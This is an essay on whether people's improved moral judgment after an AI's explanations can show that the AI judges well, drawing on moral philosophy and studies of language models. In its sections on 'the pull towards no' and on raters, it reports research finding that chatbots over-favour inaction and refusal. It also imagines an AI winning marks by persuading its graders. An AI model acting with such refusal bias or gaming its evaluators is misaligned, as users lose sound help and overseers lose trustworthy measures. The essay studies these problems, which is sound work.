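An explanation of Amina's case helps with Lena's only if what mattered in one can also matter in the other. *Generalists* in moral philosophy think moral judgment depends on principles, which would easily explain how the same thing can matter in both cases. *Particularists*, of whom Dancy is the best known, deny that it depends on principles. They hold that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing, or even count against an act, in another. In an example from the longer Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the fact that a remark would be funny can be a reason to make it, a reason not to, or no reason at all, depending on the context.

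Dancy calls this *holism* about reasons, and it goes beyond the point that one reason can outweigh another. Amina's promise still counted while she drove the cyclist to hospital, which is why she owed her colleague a message. Ravi's promise to buy the car did not count, because the seller had obtained it by deceit. *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases* (Jackson, 2016) describes Dancy's example of a borrowed book. The borrower normally has a reason to return the book because she borrowed it, but not once she learns that it is stolen. A stranger example in Dancy's encyclopedia entry is that wiping a torturer's brow may be considerate, but that gives nobody a reason to do it. Another is the question of what someone should do if she has promised not to keep her next three promises.

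If reasons behave like this, a pupil who learns from Tom's case that his friend's reliance on him mattered can't assume that reliance will matter in the next case. Dancy thinks experience can still help. Someone who has seen a feature matter in one case can think that it might well matter in another and look to see whether it does, but she would be wrong to think that it must. Dancy thinks an experienced judge knows a range of ways a feature such as cruelty can make a difference. He compares this to knowing the word "and", which competent speakers understand in both "two and two make four" and "John and Mary lifted the boulder" without relying on a single core meaning.

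So particularists can accept a weaker version of the premise, that pupils learn from an explanation what to look out for. That may be enough for the argument. But particularism suggests that pupils who turn a reason into a rule will do well on cases that resemble the lesson and badly on cases where the reason no longer applies, as happened with Ravi. A good set of unseen cases would include both kinds.

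One reply to particularism starts from how people learn moral words. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that people could not learn such words from examples unless there were a pattern to learn. A child hears adults call a limited number of acts wrong, and later applies the word to acts that nobody has discussed with her. If wrong acts had no pattern in their non-moral features, she would have nothing to go on, and would agree with other speakers about new cases only by coincidence.

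The pattern need not be simple. In their example, someone learns that an act broke a promise and thinks it wrong. He then learns that breaking the promise was necessary to save a life, and decides the act was right. When he learns that many more lives were lost as a result, he decides it was wrong after all. Other people can follow why his verdict changes each time. This argument bears directly on the teaching-transfer test, since a child who learns the word "wrong" from examples and then applies it sensibly to new cases has passed a version of that test.

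Dancy had answered a charge of this kind in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999). People may learn moral concepts from instances, he argued, but it does not follow that the instances must resemble one another in a way that only a generalist can accept. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he still considers learning from experience the hardest of three objections to the rationality of particularist thinking. His example is an adolescent who refuses to accept that tact is a virtue, sees its importance in one case, and can then apply the lesson more widely. Dancy would say that the adolescent has learned what sort of thing to look out for, whereas a generalist would say that the adolescent has extracted a principle.

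Some philosophers find this account thin. Jackson reports Brad Hooker's doubt that particularists will ever explain moral education adequately, and criticises Dancy for saying little about it. In a 1993 book, Dancy wrote that a good judge brings to each situation only a "contentless ability" to discern what matters, which comes from a successful moral education. He added that there is no real remedy for people who are past educating. If he was right, adult volunteers would be poor subjects for any test of moral teaching, however wise the teacher.

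Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge defend generalism by appealing to moral skill. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argue that people could judge new cases reliably only if a limited number of considerations can serve as reasons, and a limited number of conditions strengthen or cancel those reasons in regular ways. Critics reply that McKeever and Ridge overestimate how far moral skill extends, since a wise person might judge well in many circumstances but fail in completely new ones. Mark Lance and Margaret Little take a middle position. They hold that lying is wrong under normal conditions, which leaves room for games in which deception is part of the fun.

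On all these views, an explanation can help with ordinary new cases, and the views differ mainly about unusual ones. The argument from patterns shows at most that there is something to learn. A speaker can see at once that a sentence is ungrammatical, but even if grammar follows rules, few speakers could write them down. Similarly, a moral pattern would help explain why learning carries over to new cases, but a judge might still be unable to put the pattern into words.

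### Using a new reason well

Learning a sound reason can make a person's verdicts worse. Suppose a pupil gives promises too little weight and also tends to overlook threats. He hears about Marek, whose landlord threatened to evict him unless he promised to work weekends without pay. The landlord, counting on Marek, turned away a paid handyman. When Marek stops coming, the pupil sees nothing wrong, which is the right verdict for a poor reason. The AI then uses Tom's case to teach the pupil to care about people who have relied on a promise. Now he thinks of the landlord left without a handyman, and condemns Marek. His two mistakes had cancelled out, and the lesson corrected the one about promises but not the one about threats.

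More teaching would probably help this pupil, and Ravi's case is the obvious next lesson. People who appreciate more of what matters should usually judge better, which is enough because the premise only has to hold on average. But a short course may leave many pupils at the same stage, and a small set of unseen cases may happen to include several like Marek's.

A gain on written cases may also shrink in real life. Dancy describes *special pleading*, in which a person thinks an act would be wrong for others but not for her. Pupils who judge strangers such as Lena and Marek are not tempted to do this. But they may set aside what they learned about reliance when they have promised to help a friend move house and someone offers them a concert ticket.

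### Good teachers who judge badly

Inferring the AI's judgment from the pupils' gain is riskier, because good teaching can come from skills other than good judgment. Tennis players learn from coaches they could easily beat, since spotting a fault in a stroke and playing the stroke are different skills. A chess coach may even be worse than his pupil at choosing moves, which is the skill he teaches. He can still help her by noticing that she plays too fast after losing a piece and having her write down her opponent's threats before each move. A moral teacher could similarly help pupils by having them list everyone an act affects before they judge it, even if the teacher's own verdicts were poor.

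Landes and colleagues favour a Socratic adviser, which would question users instead of telling them what to do. In Plato's *Theaetetus*, Socrates compares his own questioning to the work of a midwife who is past bearing children. An AI that asked "Who was counting on her?" about Lena might help pupils a great deal. Choosing good questions takes some judgment, but probably less than answering them.

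A speaker can even prompt an insight by accident. Landes and colleagues imagine two coworkers, Sonja and Rahij, who have a running joke that the other has messed up the statistics in a new paper. One day the joke makes Sonja think back over her draft, and she finds a real mistake that Rahij didn't know about. They add that Sonja could have learned just as much from a text-to-speech program whose gibberish happened to sound like the joke. False statements can help too. An adviser might say that eating steak is right because it will bring the diner the most pleasure. A diner who had half believed this common reason for ordering meat may see for herself what is wrong with it once she hears it stated.

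Accidents like these are unlikely to produce a steady gain. Rahij makes the same joke whether or not there is a mistake. In another version of the story, Sonja laughs off the joke. She has good reason to check her work only when Billy, a colleague with extensive training in statistics, seriously asks whether she ran the right tests. An AI whose remarks were unrelated to the truth would probably confuse pupils at least as often as it helped them.

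Good questions are a greater problem for the test because they could reliably help pupils. Experimenters could give another group of pupils a fixed list of questions, such as "who does this affect?" and "what had they been led to expect?", and no explanations. If that group did as well as the pupils who received the AI's explanations, the gain would be weak evidence about the AI's own moral judgment.

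An AI may also teach some subjects well and judge badly on others. Bentham's Bulldog warns that careful reasoning may only make a thinker's beliefs more consistent, so someone who starts from the wrong assumptions stays wrong. An AI with sensible assumptions about promises and terrible ones about animals could teach the cases about Tom, Amina and Ravi very well, but that would be no reason to trust its judgment about farming.

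### Expertise as the power to help

Some philosophers define expertise by what experts can do for other people. Goldman (2018) proposes that a person is an expert in a field if and only if she can help others, especially laypeople, to solve problems or carry out tasks in it that they could not manage alone. She can do so by imparting her knowledge or skills. If expertise means this, a teacher who enables pupils to solve a wide range of new moral problems comes close to being a moral expert by definition. But an adviser who gave correct verdicts and nothing else would arguably qualify too, even if nobody learned to judge alone.

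Croce, in *On What It Takes to Be an Expert*, calls this a novice-oriented account and argues against it. In one of his examples, Emma has read an introductory medical textbook and belongs to a closed community whose leader pretends to cure the sick with spiritual powers. Goldman would not count her as an expert, because he also requires experts to reach some minimum level of knowledge. Croce thinks a novice-oriented account has no good reason to exclude her, since she can help her neighbours learn the truth about medicine. A moral teacher with badly informed pupils might likewise need to know only slightly more than they do.

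Croce prefers a research-oriented account, which defines experts as people who can advance their field by correctly answering its disputed questions. Grundmann, in *Experts*, draws on Croce's work to make two objections to novice-oriented accounts, which define expertise by the ability to help novices. Experts may be unable to teach, and a good teacher need not be an expert, since even someone largely incompetent in a field can help others form a few true beliefs.

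These objections seem right about what expertise is, but the teaching-transfer test only requires good teaching to be a sign of good judgment. Doctors take temperatures even though people can have an infection without a fever, or a fever without an infection. Croce's own definition is no easier to use as a test in ethics, because people can't check whether an AI has found the true answers to disputed moral questions.

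Another of Croce's examples gives some support for looking at the pupils. He imagines a herbalist who suspends judgment about everything in conventional medical research, and so has no false beliefs about an experimental cancer treatment. The oncologists testing it may well have some, but anyone who wanted to know about the treatment would still do better to ask them. Similarly, an AI that answered every hard moral question with "it depends" would make few errors and might do well on a test that only counted errors, but its pupils would learn very little.

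### How much a gain should change one's mind

The strength of the evidence depends on how often AIs that judge better than their pupils produce a gain, and how often other AIs do. Nobody knows these rates, so the numbers here are invented to illustrate the reasoning. Suppose that, for an AI that judges better than its pupils, each of the four premises has an 88 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold. The chance that all four hold is 0.88⁴, or about 60 per cent. Ignoring other routes to a gain, this AI would produce one about 60 per cent of the time. Suppose also that an AI that judges no better than its pupils produces a gain 30 per cent of the time, through useful questions, well-chosen exercises or luck.

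Someone who starts with even odds that the AI is a better judge can update them with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

probability of a better judge after a gain = (0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.30 ÷ 0.45 ≈ 67%

probability of a better judge after no gain = (0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.20 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 36%

A gain doubles the odds, from 1:1 to 2:1, and a failure lowers them to 4:7. Both results should change the person's mind somewhat, and neither comes close to settling the question. Other assumptions make the test more or less informative:

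| Situation | Chance of a gain from a better judge | Chance of a gain from another AI | Probability of a better judge after a gain | Probability after no gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 60% | 30% | 67% | 36% |
| Almost any competent teaching helps | 60% | 50% | 55% | 44% |
| Comparison groups rule out most other causes | 60% | 10% | 86% | 31% |
| The AI's insights are mostly beyond its pupils | 35% | 30% | 54% | 48% |

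Including a comparison group that receives only a list of questions could make a success much more convincing as evidence of the AI's good judgment. If the AI's best insights are too difficult for its pupils to grasp, neither success nor failure much changes the odds that its judgment is good.

The starting odds also matter. With the original rates, someone who gave the AI a one-in-ten chance of being the better judge should raise that to about 18 per cent if its pupils improve. Repeating the same experiment would not double the odds again, because an AI that teaches well despite mediocre judgment would probably succeed with the next group of pupils for the same reasons. A second experiment would provide more evidence if the AI had to teach a different area of morality, or if its pupils had to outperform those of a skilled questioner who offered no opinions.

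## What counts as judging better when there is no answer key

When experimenters assign people to groups at random, the groups should start out about equally good at judging cases. The experimenters can then estimate the transfer gain from the final scores alone:

transfer gain = (mean score of taught people on unseen cases) − (mean score of untaught people on the same cases)

The same answers can show a gain or a loss, depending on how they are scored. Suppose an AI's lessons make people stricter about promises, and 60 per cent of the taught group say that Daniel must keep his late father's shop open, compared with 40 per cent of the untaught group. The taught group scores 20 points higher on this case if that verdict counts as correct, and 20 points lower if it counts as mistaken. Scoring the considerations people mention instead of their verdicts might show a gain, a loss or no difference.

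### Settled cases

A *settled case* is one that nearly all careful people agree on, as they mostly would about Lena. Experimenters can collect such cases, keep them out of the lessons, and score pupils by how often they give the agreed verdict. This is the closest thing ethics has to an ordinary exam, and it would show if an AI's lessons led people to excuse Lena or condemn Amina.

Many settled cases are too easy to show improvement. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026), human annotators compared pairs of options, and three language models then judged the same pairs. Where at least four annotators agreed on the better option, the models chose it in 238 to 242 of 242 pairs. People would probably do nearly as well. If people score 97 per cent before any teaching, teaching can raise their score by at most three points. The useful cases are those that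 people often get wrong at first but agree on after careful thought. Experimenters would have to find them by trying cases out on people who won't take part in the study.

A widely shared moral judgment can also be wrong. In many past societies, nearly everyone with a reputation for good judgment accepted slavery, so a pupil who condemned it would have scored worse on a test of agreement with them. Such a test is therefore better at detecting harmful teaching than at detecting teaching that improves on common opinion.

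Snoswell and colleagues found that 75 per cent of the 69 papers they surveyed scored language models' verdicts against a reference answer. They argue that no such "ground truth" is available except in extreme cases, because reasonable people disagree about most complex moral problems. Combining many people's judgments may not help, because the result can be inconsistent. Suppose Daniel must keep the shop open only if his promise still binds him and a binding promise would outweigh his children's schooling. One judge accepts both claims, a second accepts only the first, and a third accepts only the second. A majority accepts each claim, but two of the three judges conclude that he may close the shop.

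Snoswell and colleagues would rather ask whether a verdict falls within the range that reasonable people could accept, a test that only 15 per cent of the papers used. Under this test, pupils could get full marks for either answer about Daniel and would lose marks only for clearly unreasonable verdicts. That is fairer, but it can't detect when a pupil moves from one reasonable verdict to a better one.

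### Changing one detail at a time

A *minimal pair* consists of two cases that differ in one feature only. If the ambulance crew has not yet arrived and nobody else is there to help, Lena has a much better excuse for missing her friend's exam. Other changes, such as the name of the road or the subject of the exam, should make no difference. Experimenters can score a pupil on both kinds of change:

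sensitivity = share of relevant changes after which the pupil's judgment moves in the right direction

stability = share of irrelevant changes after which the pupil's judgment stays the same

A pupil who condemns everyone will be perfectly stable but completely insensitive, so neither number is enough alone. This measure has the advantage that people who disagree about a verdict may still agree about which way a detail should shift it. Someone who thinks Lena was right to stop can accept that the ambulance crew's presence weakens her excuse. Experimenters would need to ask pupils to rate how wrong the act was, since a pupil's judgment might shift in the right direction without changing from "right" to "wrong".

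One weakness is that whoever writes the pairs must make a moral judgment about which features matter. Writers can also change more than they intended. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), two reviewers checked 100 edited dilemmas. Both thought every edit preserved the central conflict, but only 94 per cent of the edits passed all the checks.

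Their study used 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Trivial edits changed 7.5 per cent of four models' verdicts, which is hardly more than noise, because the models' verdicts changed on 4 to 13 per cent of dilemmas between runs on identical text. Retelling the story from a different point of view changed 24.3 per cent of verdicts. The format of the question mattered even more, with verdicts matching only 67.6 per cent of the time across formats for much the same question. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could affect models' answers.

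*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) reports that morally irrelevant rewording strongly affected whether four models committed a violation. Three other models committed no violations in 27,000 trials.

Testing people would require a different procedure from testing a language model, which can read two versions of a story with no memory of the first. A person will recognise the story and may repeat an answer to appear consistent. Experimenters could leave several days between versions, or give each version to different people. The second method shows how much wording affects a group, but not which of its members judge consistently. People also change their minds for no particular reason, so some should judge an identical case twice to measure how often this happens. Experimenters should vary the order of the cases too, since order can affect even professional philosophers' judgments.

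### The pull towards "no"

Pupils could pick up one particular sensitivity to wording from an AI. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of a person whose roommate has a serious problem during an important call. A language model tends to answer no when asked whether to leave the meeting to help, and also when asked whether to stay in the meeting rather than help.

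The finding comes from Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. They first gave 22 dilemmas to several models and to 285 people from a representative American sample. In the dilemmas that set harms and benefits against moral rules, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. A second study, with 474 people and reworded questions, found the same preference. Most models also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. A third study, with 491 people and everyday dilemmas from Reddit, found both biases again. According to 404 Media, the gap between "yes" and "no" answers to opposite wordings averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 in the four models.

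The fourth study looked for the cause of the biases. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that a version of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned as a chatbot had strong biases of both kinds, while the version without that training did not. The biases seem to come from training meant to make chatbots behave well.

Later tests show that the preference varies a lot between models. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) contains 218 dilemmas, each in two versions. In one, a driver has badly injured a deer, and a friend who knows how to kill it humanely is waiting for the driver's go-ahead. In the other, the friend will kill the deer unless the driver objects. The model is asked whether the driver should give the go-ahead in the first version and whether the driver should stop the friend in the second. Answering "no" both times leaves the deer to suffer in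 one version and lets it die in the other. Eight models gave this pair of answers in 6 to 55 per cent of the dilemmas, and in each of three model families the larger model did so less often. The model with the lowest rate, Gemini 2.0 Flash, had the opposite problem, answering "yes" to both versions in 23 per cent of dilemmas.

Two "no" answers about the roommate are contradictory on any moral view, because the person has to either leave the meeting or stay in it. But in the deer case, someone who thinks it is worse to intervene than to let events take their course could sincerely answer "no" both times. Lee and colleagues say that their measure does not imply that action or inaction is morally superior. Experimenters could count contradictions as errors and report any preference for inaction separately.

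An AI with this preference might give pupils many good reasons for staying out of things and few for stepping in. Even if each reason were sound, the pupils could become too cautious. They would be right that Lena should have driven past the accident, but wrong that Amina should have driven past the injured cyclist. A careless test might reward them, since someone who answers "no" to everything scores 80 per cent if "no" is the right answer to 80 per cent of the questions. This mistake is easy to make with standard dilemmas because, as Baron and Goodwin (2020) point out in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, the option with the better consequences requires action, while following the moral rule requires only inaction. Asking about each case in both directions would show whether pupils were following a rule or just avoiding action.

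Nobody has shown that pupils inherit the bias. Dolan quotes Maier saying the studies did not examine how users react to the advice.

### Noticing what nobody pointed out

We can learn little from a verdict about what a person noticed, as the example of the journalists Anna and Xavier showed. In *Discerning What Matters*, presented at the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI conference, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) tried to measure more than the verdict by dividing moral competence into five parts: identifying the relevant features of a case, weighing them, giving the moral reason each one matters, combining the reasons into an overall judgment, and recognising what further information would help.

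In the first experiment, six language models and a group of ordinary people answered questions about 12 published scenarios. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs, choosing which was better on each of the five parts. No model's answers did significantly worse than the human answers on any part, and several models' answers did better.

The second experiment used 12 new scenarios, removed the morally loaded language, and buried the relevant features among irrelevant details. This time 586 people compared the answers. Three of the six models were now significantly worse than ordinary people at identifying the relevant features. The weakest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a clear but moderate disadvantage, with the estimated difference implying that a rater would prefer the human answer about 59 per cent of the time.

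The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones seem to be less affected by irrelevant material. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, gave eight newer models 1,000 scenarios with and without such material. Adding it often changed how many features a model listed, but the content of the lists stayed much the same. On a measure of similarity in meaning with a maximum of 1, each model's lists for the two versions averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for unrelated scenarios. The measure shows whether a model lists the same features both times but not whether they are the right ones, so a model that gave the same vague list for every scenario would get a perfect score.

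The buried-feature design would suit human pupils well. Lena's story could run to two pages about the traffic, the radio and her friend's revision notes, with a single mention of the ambulance crew already treating the only casualty. Experimenters should first ask an open question, such as "What do you think of what Lena did?", because asking for a list of morally relevant features prompts people to look for them. They should also score every answer. For their human comparison, Kilov and colleagues chose the best of four to six answers to each scenario, which was reasonable for a study of AI. In a teaching experiment, choosing only the best answers would measure only the most articulate pupils.

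Experimenters could instead score answers against a list of considerations written in advance. *MoReBench* (2025) scores AI systems this way. Its rubrics contain 23,018 criteria, written by 53 experts in moral philosophy, who weighted each one from −3 (critically harmful to the answer) to +3 (critically important). An ideal answer meets all the positive criteria and none of the negative ones.

A simplified rubric for Lena's case might give 3 points for mentioning that her friend was relying on her, 2 for noticing that the ambulance crew didn't need her, 1 for suggesting that she owes an apology, and 2 for avoiding the claim that accidents always excuse broken promises. A pupil who mentions only the friend's reliance and avoids the false claim earns 5 points out of 8. A blank page earns 2 points for avoiding the false claim. Giving points for what an answer leaves out may be part of why models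 do well at avoiding harm. On average, they satisfied 81.1 per cent of the criteria about harmless outcomes but only 47.9 per cent of those about integrating different considerations logically.

Unlike a test of verdicts, these lists can credit good reasoning on both sides. In a check on 30 scenarios, experts wrote high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions, and the two sets' average scores, 0.53 and 0.55, did not differ significantly. Because a list that treats both conclusions equally cannot show which one is better, it can complement a test of verdicts but not replace it.

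Longer answers also have more chances to satisfy the criteria. *MoReBench* therefore includes a second score that divides by length, and experimenters would need a similar correction if pupils had learned to write answers as long as a chatbot's. Sliwa's Julie, who is inarticulate, would score badly with or without the correction. A fixed list also gives no credit for good points that its writers missed, though these are what we would most hope to learn from a better judge. Experimenters could let graders add new considerations as they read, without knowing who wrote which answer, and then re-mark everyone against the longer list.

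### Consistency across cases

People often excuse in a friend what they condemn in a stranger. Experimenters can test for this by giving pupils pairs of cases that are alike in everything that matters and scoring how often they give both the same verdict. They can also ask pupils to state a principle and check whether their later verdicts follow it. AI systems sometimes fail such tests. Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials with nine models and found that people's protected attributes significantly biased all nine in ethical dilemmas.

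Consistency doesn't guarantee good judgment, since a committed bigot may be very consistent. Learning can also make people less consistent for a while. Someone who believes that breaking a promise is always wrong will judge every broken promise the same way. After a lesson on Ravi and the dishonest car seller, she may recognise some exceptions and miss others, and her verdicts will be less consistent but more often right.

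Snoswell and colleagues found that 41 per cent of papers tested consistency, which they treat as one of four marks of a reasonable agent. The others are reaching verdicts within an acceptable range, supporting them with adequate reasons, and making reasonable mistakes. The kinds of mistakes pupils make could help show how well they judge. If two groups make the same number of errors, a group that misjudges close calls judges better than one that excuses cruelty.

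### Raters the AI has not taught

Expert lists and minimal pairs can test only what their writers thought of, but a human rater can recognise an unexpected good point or a subtle misunderstanding. The rater should not know whether the person answering had lessons from an AI, since admiring or distrusting AI might affect the marks they give.

Raters agree more than they would by chance, but only modestly. In the two experiments in *Discerning What Matters*, an average of 72 and 73 per cent of raters sided with the majority on each comparison. The design implies roughly nine to twelve raters per comparison, and if that many chose at random, a little over 60 per cent would side with the majority on average. The raters also rated professional philosophers' answers no higher than ordinary people's. Perhaps the philosophers were no better at judging those cases, or perhaps they were better and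 the raters could not recognise it. The second possibility is another case of Cholbi's credentials problem, with raters in place of people who need advice.

Style can also distort the ratings, as Kilov and colleagues acknowledge. Pupils who have spent hours with a chatbot may write more like one, and raters may score them higher for polished prose. Showing raters only a plain list of each person's verdicts and reasons would reduce this advantage.

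The raters must not have learned from the same AI as the pupils. Suppose an AI persuades both its pupils and the raters that the suffering of farm animals hardly matters. The pupils' marks go up even though their judgment has got worse, because the raters are now measuring something close to *simulation accuracy*, the share of cases on which a pupil's answer matches the AI's. An AI could therefore produce a large transfer gain just by being persuasive. The people who choose the settled cases, write the minimal pairs or draw up the lists of considerations must not have learned from the AI either. They should finish their work before the lessons begin and without consulting the AI.

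This is a practical concern, because AI advice changes people's moral decisions. In a study of twenty dilemmas, Wolff found that both altruistic and egoistic advice had an effect, and that advice from an AI was as persuasive as advice from a person. Raters free from an AI's influence may be hard to find. Kilov and colleagues cite research in which AI contributed to as many as 45 per cent of answers to a survey, so raters recruited online might use a chatbot to do the marking, possibly the same one that taught the pupils. It would help to supervise the marking and to ask raters which AI systems they use for advice.

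Replacing human raters with a different AI avoids the simplest form of the problem. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva left the model that wrote their edited dilemmas out of the group that judged them, because models may favour their own text. But different AI systems may share the same mistakes, and a grader needs the moral ability that the experiment is trying to measure. Kilov and colleagues say that having one language model judge another's moral sensitivity is like having students "mark each other's homework".

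### The learner's own later view

Pupils could also judge whether they have improved. Several months after the lessons, experimenters could show each pupil two of her own answers to the same case, one from before the lessons and one from after, without saying which is which. The score would be the share of cases on which she prefers the later answer. This would help identify pupils who went along with the AI but changed their minds after thinking it over or talking to other people. Each pupil would also be judging by her own values, which an outside rater may not share.

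But people who have changed their minds usually approve of the change, whether or not it was an improvement. Nguyen's Klan member chose an adviser who made him worse, and he would probably see his earlier doubts as weakness. A pupil may also recognise which answer is newer, or may have kept using the AI in the meantime. Experimenters could partly address these problems by having her first read the best objections to both answers, written by people the AI has not taught. If she still prefers the later answer, that is better evidence of improvement than her first impression, though it may only show that the AI's influence is lasting.

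### Whether every yardstick takes a side

Each of these measures assumes some moral view. Someone has to decide whose agreement makes a case settled and which features are irrelevant. Even removing a bias doesn't necessarily improve judgment, as the title of Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, suggests. A critic could conclude that a transfer gain shows only that pupils have moved closer to the experimenters' opinions.

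The critic is right that no yardstick is neutral, but they do not all assume the same things. A bigot may pass a consistency test and fail on settled cases. A pupil who has learned to write impressive answers may win over the raters and then reverse her verdict when the question changes. If yardsticks fail in different ways, a group that does better on all of them probably has better judgment. The following scores are invented:

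| Yardstick | Untaught group | Taught by AI A | Taught by AI B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled cases judged correctly | 88% | 93% | 90% |
| Correct response to relevant changes | 61% | 72% | 60% |
| Same verdict after rewording | 78% | 84% | 70% |
| Listed considerations mentioned | 40% | 47% | 58% |
| Preferred by raters to a typical untaught answer | 50% | 58% | 66% |

People taught by AI A do better than the untaught group on every measure, so they rank higher whatever weight each measure gets. People taught by AI B mention more considerations and please the raters, but a case's wording affects their judgments more than it affects the untaught group's, so they may have learned to sound thoughtful without judging better. Ranking A against B requires deciding which measures matter more, and people with different moral views may decide differently.

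Agreement between yardsticks is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose each of three yardsticks has a 70 per cent chance of putting the better of two groups first. If their errors are independent and all three agree, the chance that they are right is 0.7³ ÷ (0.7³ + 0.3³) = 0.343 ÷ 0.370, or about 93 per cent. If they share a bias that makes them always err together, the second and third yardsticks add no information, and the chance is still 70 per cent.

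Experimenters can reduce the overlap by using graders who disagree about ethics. *MoReBench* includes 150 scenarios for which experts wrote criteria under one of five moral theories. Models averaged 65.9 per cent under Kant's ethics of duty and 64.8 per cent under Bentham's utilitarianism, which judges acts by the happiness they produce, but 58.0 per cent under Aristotle's ethics of virtue. People who learn from an AI's explanations might likewise improve by a utilitarian's standards and get worse by an Aristotelian's. If they improved by both, neither grader could dismiss the gain as mere agreement with the other's theory.

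Graders from different schools of philosophy may still share prejudices if their backgrounds are similar. Of the experts who wrote the criteria for *MoReBench*, 55 per cent came from the United States and 74 per cent were men, so a shared prejudice could appear in the lists for all five theories. The graders need to come from different ways of life as well.

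## Telling understanding from imitation of the AI

People who spend a week discussing broken promises with an AI learn a lot about it. They may notice that it is strict about cancelled favours and lenient about medical emergencies, and use this to guess what it would say about Lena. When the AI is right, someone who correctly guesses its verdict gets the same mark as someone who understands the reasons. To tell the two apart, experimenters need cases and questions that someone who only imitates the AI will probably answer differently from someone who understands.

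### Predicting the teacher

Research on explaining AI systems has formalized teaching by explanation. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, proposed judging an explanation by how much it helps a student predict the teacher's decisions on new cases. In their example, prospective graduate students study past applications and the admission committee's decisions, then try to predict its decisions on other applications. Their predictions should improve if the committee gave its reasons, but a note saying that it had received far too many applications would not help.

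The score is simulation accuracy, which they define as:

A(f_S, f_T) = E_x[ 1{f_S(x) = f_T(x)} ]

Here f_S(x) is the student's answer to case x and f_T(x) is the teacher's. The term 1{...} equals 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't, and E_x means the average over unseen cases. The value of the explanations is the difference they make to this score:

value of explanations = A(student who saw decisions and explanations, teacher) − A(student who saw decisions only, teacher)

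This closely resembles the transfer gain over a verdict-only group. The students also lose access to explanations before the test, because an explanation can give away the answer. Pruthi and colleagues showed this with language models that classified film reviews as positive or negative. One sham explanation highlighted the opening words of a review if the teacher's answer was positive and the next few words if it was negative. A student with access to the highlighting during the test could get the answer from its position alone. When the highlighting appeared only in training, it made students match the teacher less often. In one comparison, students trained on 2,000 such examples matched the teacher on 88.3 per cent of new reviews, compared with 92.6 per cent for students trained without highlighting. Students trained with highlighting on the words the teacher had weighted most heavily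 matched it on 95.2 per cent.

But the formula doesn't include the correct answer to a case. That makes sense if the aim is to explain a model, since a good explanation should also help people foresee the model's mistakes. If the formula were used to test moral teaching, however, a pupil who repeated every one of the AI's mistakes would get full marks, and one who judged those cases correctly would lose marks.

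Pruthi and colleagues faced the reverse problem when they tried their method on people. The teacher model classified 93.5 per cent of the reviews correctly, so a person who ignored it and read the reviews well would have seemed to predict it well. They therefore chose reviews so that the model was wrong about half of them, and a perfect judge of film reviews would match it only about 50 per cent of the time. Thirty people took part, in three groups averaging ten people each. The two groups shown explanations from established methods matched the model on 68 and 69 per cent of the unseen reviews, and the group shown randomly highlighted words matched it on 75 per cent. None of the differences was statistically significant. With so few people, the study could have missed a useful explanation, and a moral teaching experiment of that size could easily miss a real gain.

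### The cases the AI gets wrong

An invented example shows how much depends on the choice of cases. Each case has two possible verdicts, and the AI is right about 90 per cent of them. Untaught people are right 60 per cent of the time, whether or not the AI is. The taught groups do equally well where the AI is right, but where it is wrong the verdict-only group scores 45 per cent and the explanation group 65 per cent. Their overall scores are:

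verdict-only group = 0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 45% = 67.5% + 4.5% = 72%

explanation group = 0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 65% = 67.5% + 6.5% = 74%

| Group | Correct where the AI is right | Correct where the AI is wrong | Correct overall | Simulation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untaught | 60% | 60% | 60% | 58% |
| Verdict-only | 75% | 45% | 72% | 73% |
| Explanation | 75% | 65% | 74% | 71% |

The taught groups have almost the same overall scores, which hides a large difference on the cases the AI gets wrong. On those cases, the verdict-only group scores 15 points below people who had no lessons, so it seems to have learned the AI's mistakes along with its correct judgments. The explanation group scores 5 points above people who had no lessons. Simulation accuracy ranks the groups in the wrong order, because it counts each mistake the verdict-only group shares with the AI as a success.

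Experimenters also need fewer people if they compare only the cases the AI gets wrong. If every answer were independent, they would need about 7,700 answers from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference in overall scores at the usual 5 per cent significance level. They would need fewer than 100 if they compared only the cases the AI gets wrong. Both figures would be higher in practice, because each pupil judges many cases and her answers are not independent, but the ratio gives a fair idea of how much smaller the experiment could be.

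Experimenters can therefore include many more of the AI's errors than a random sample would contain, as Pruthi and colleagues did, and score pupils against the right answer instead of the AI's. If the AI were wrong on half the test cases, the verdict-only group would score 60 per cent, no better than the untaught group, and the explanation group would score 70 per cent.

Someone has to know where the AI is wrong, which again raises the problem of what standard to judge answers by. The safest test cases are settled ones that the AI misjudges, but an advanced AI may misjudge very few of them, and its mistakes on disputed questions may be of another kind. The gap between the groups' overall scores also shrinks as the AI improves. With the same scores in each column, an AI that was right about 99 per cent of cases would leave a gap of only 0.2 points. Imitating such an AI would serve pupils well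 most of the time, but it would be hard to tell whether they were only imitating it.

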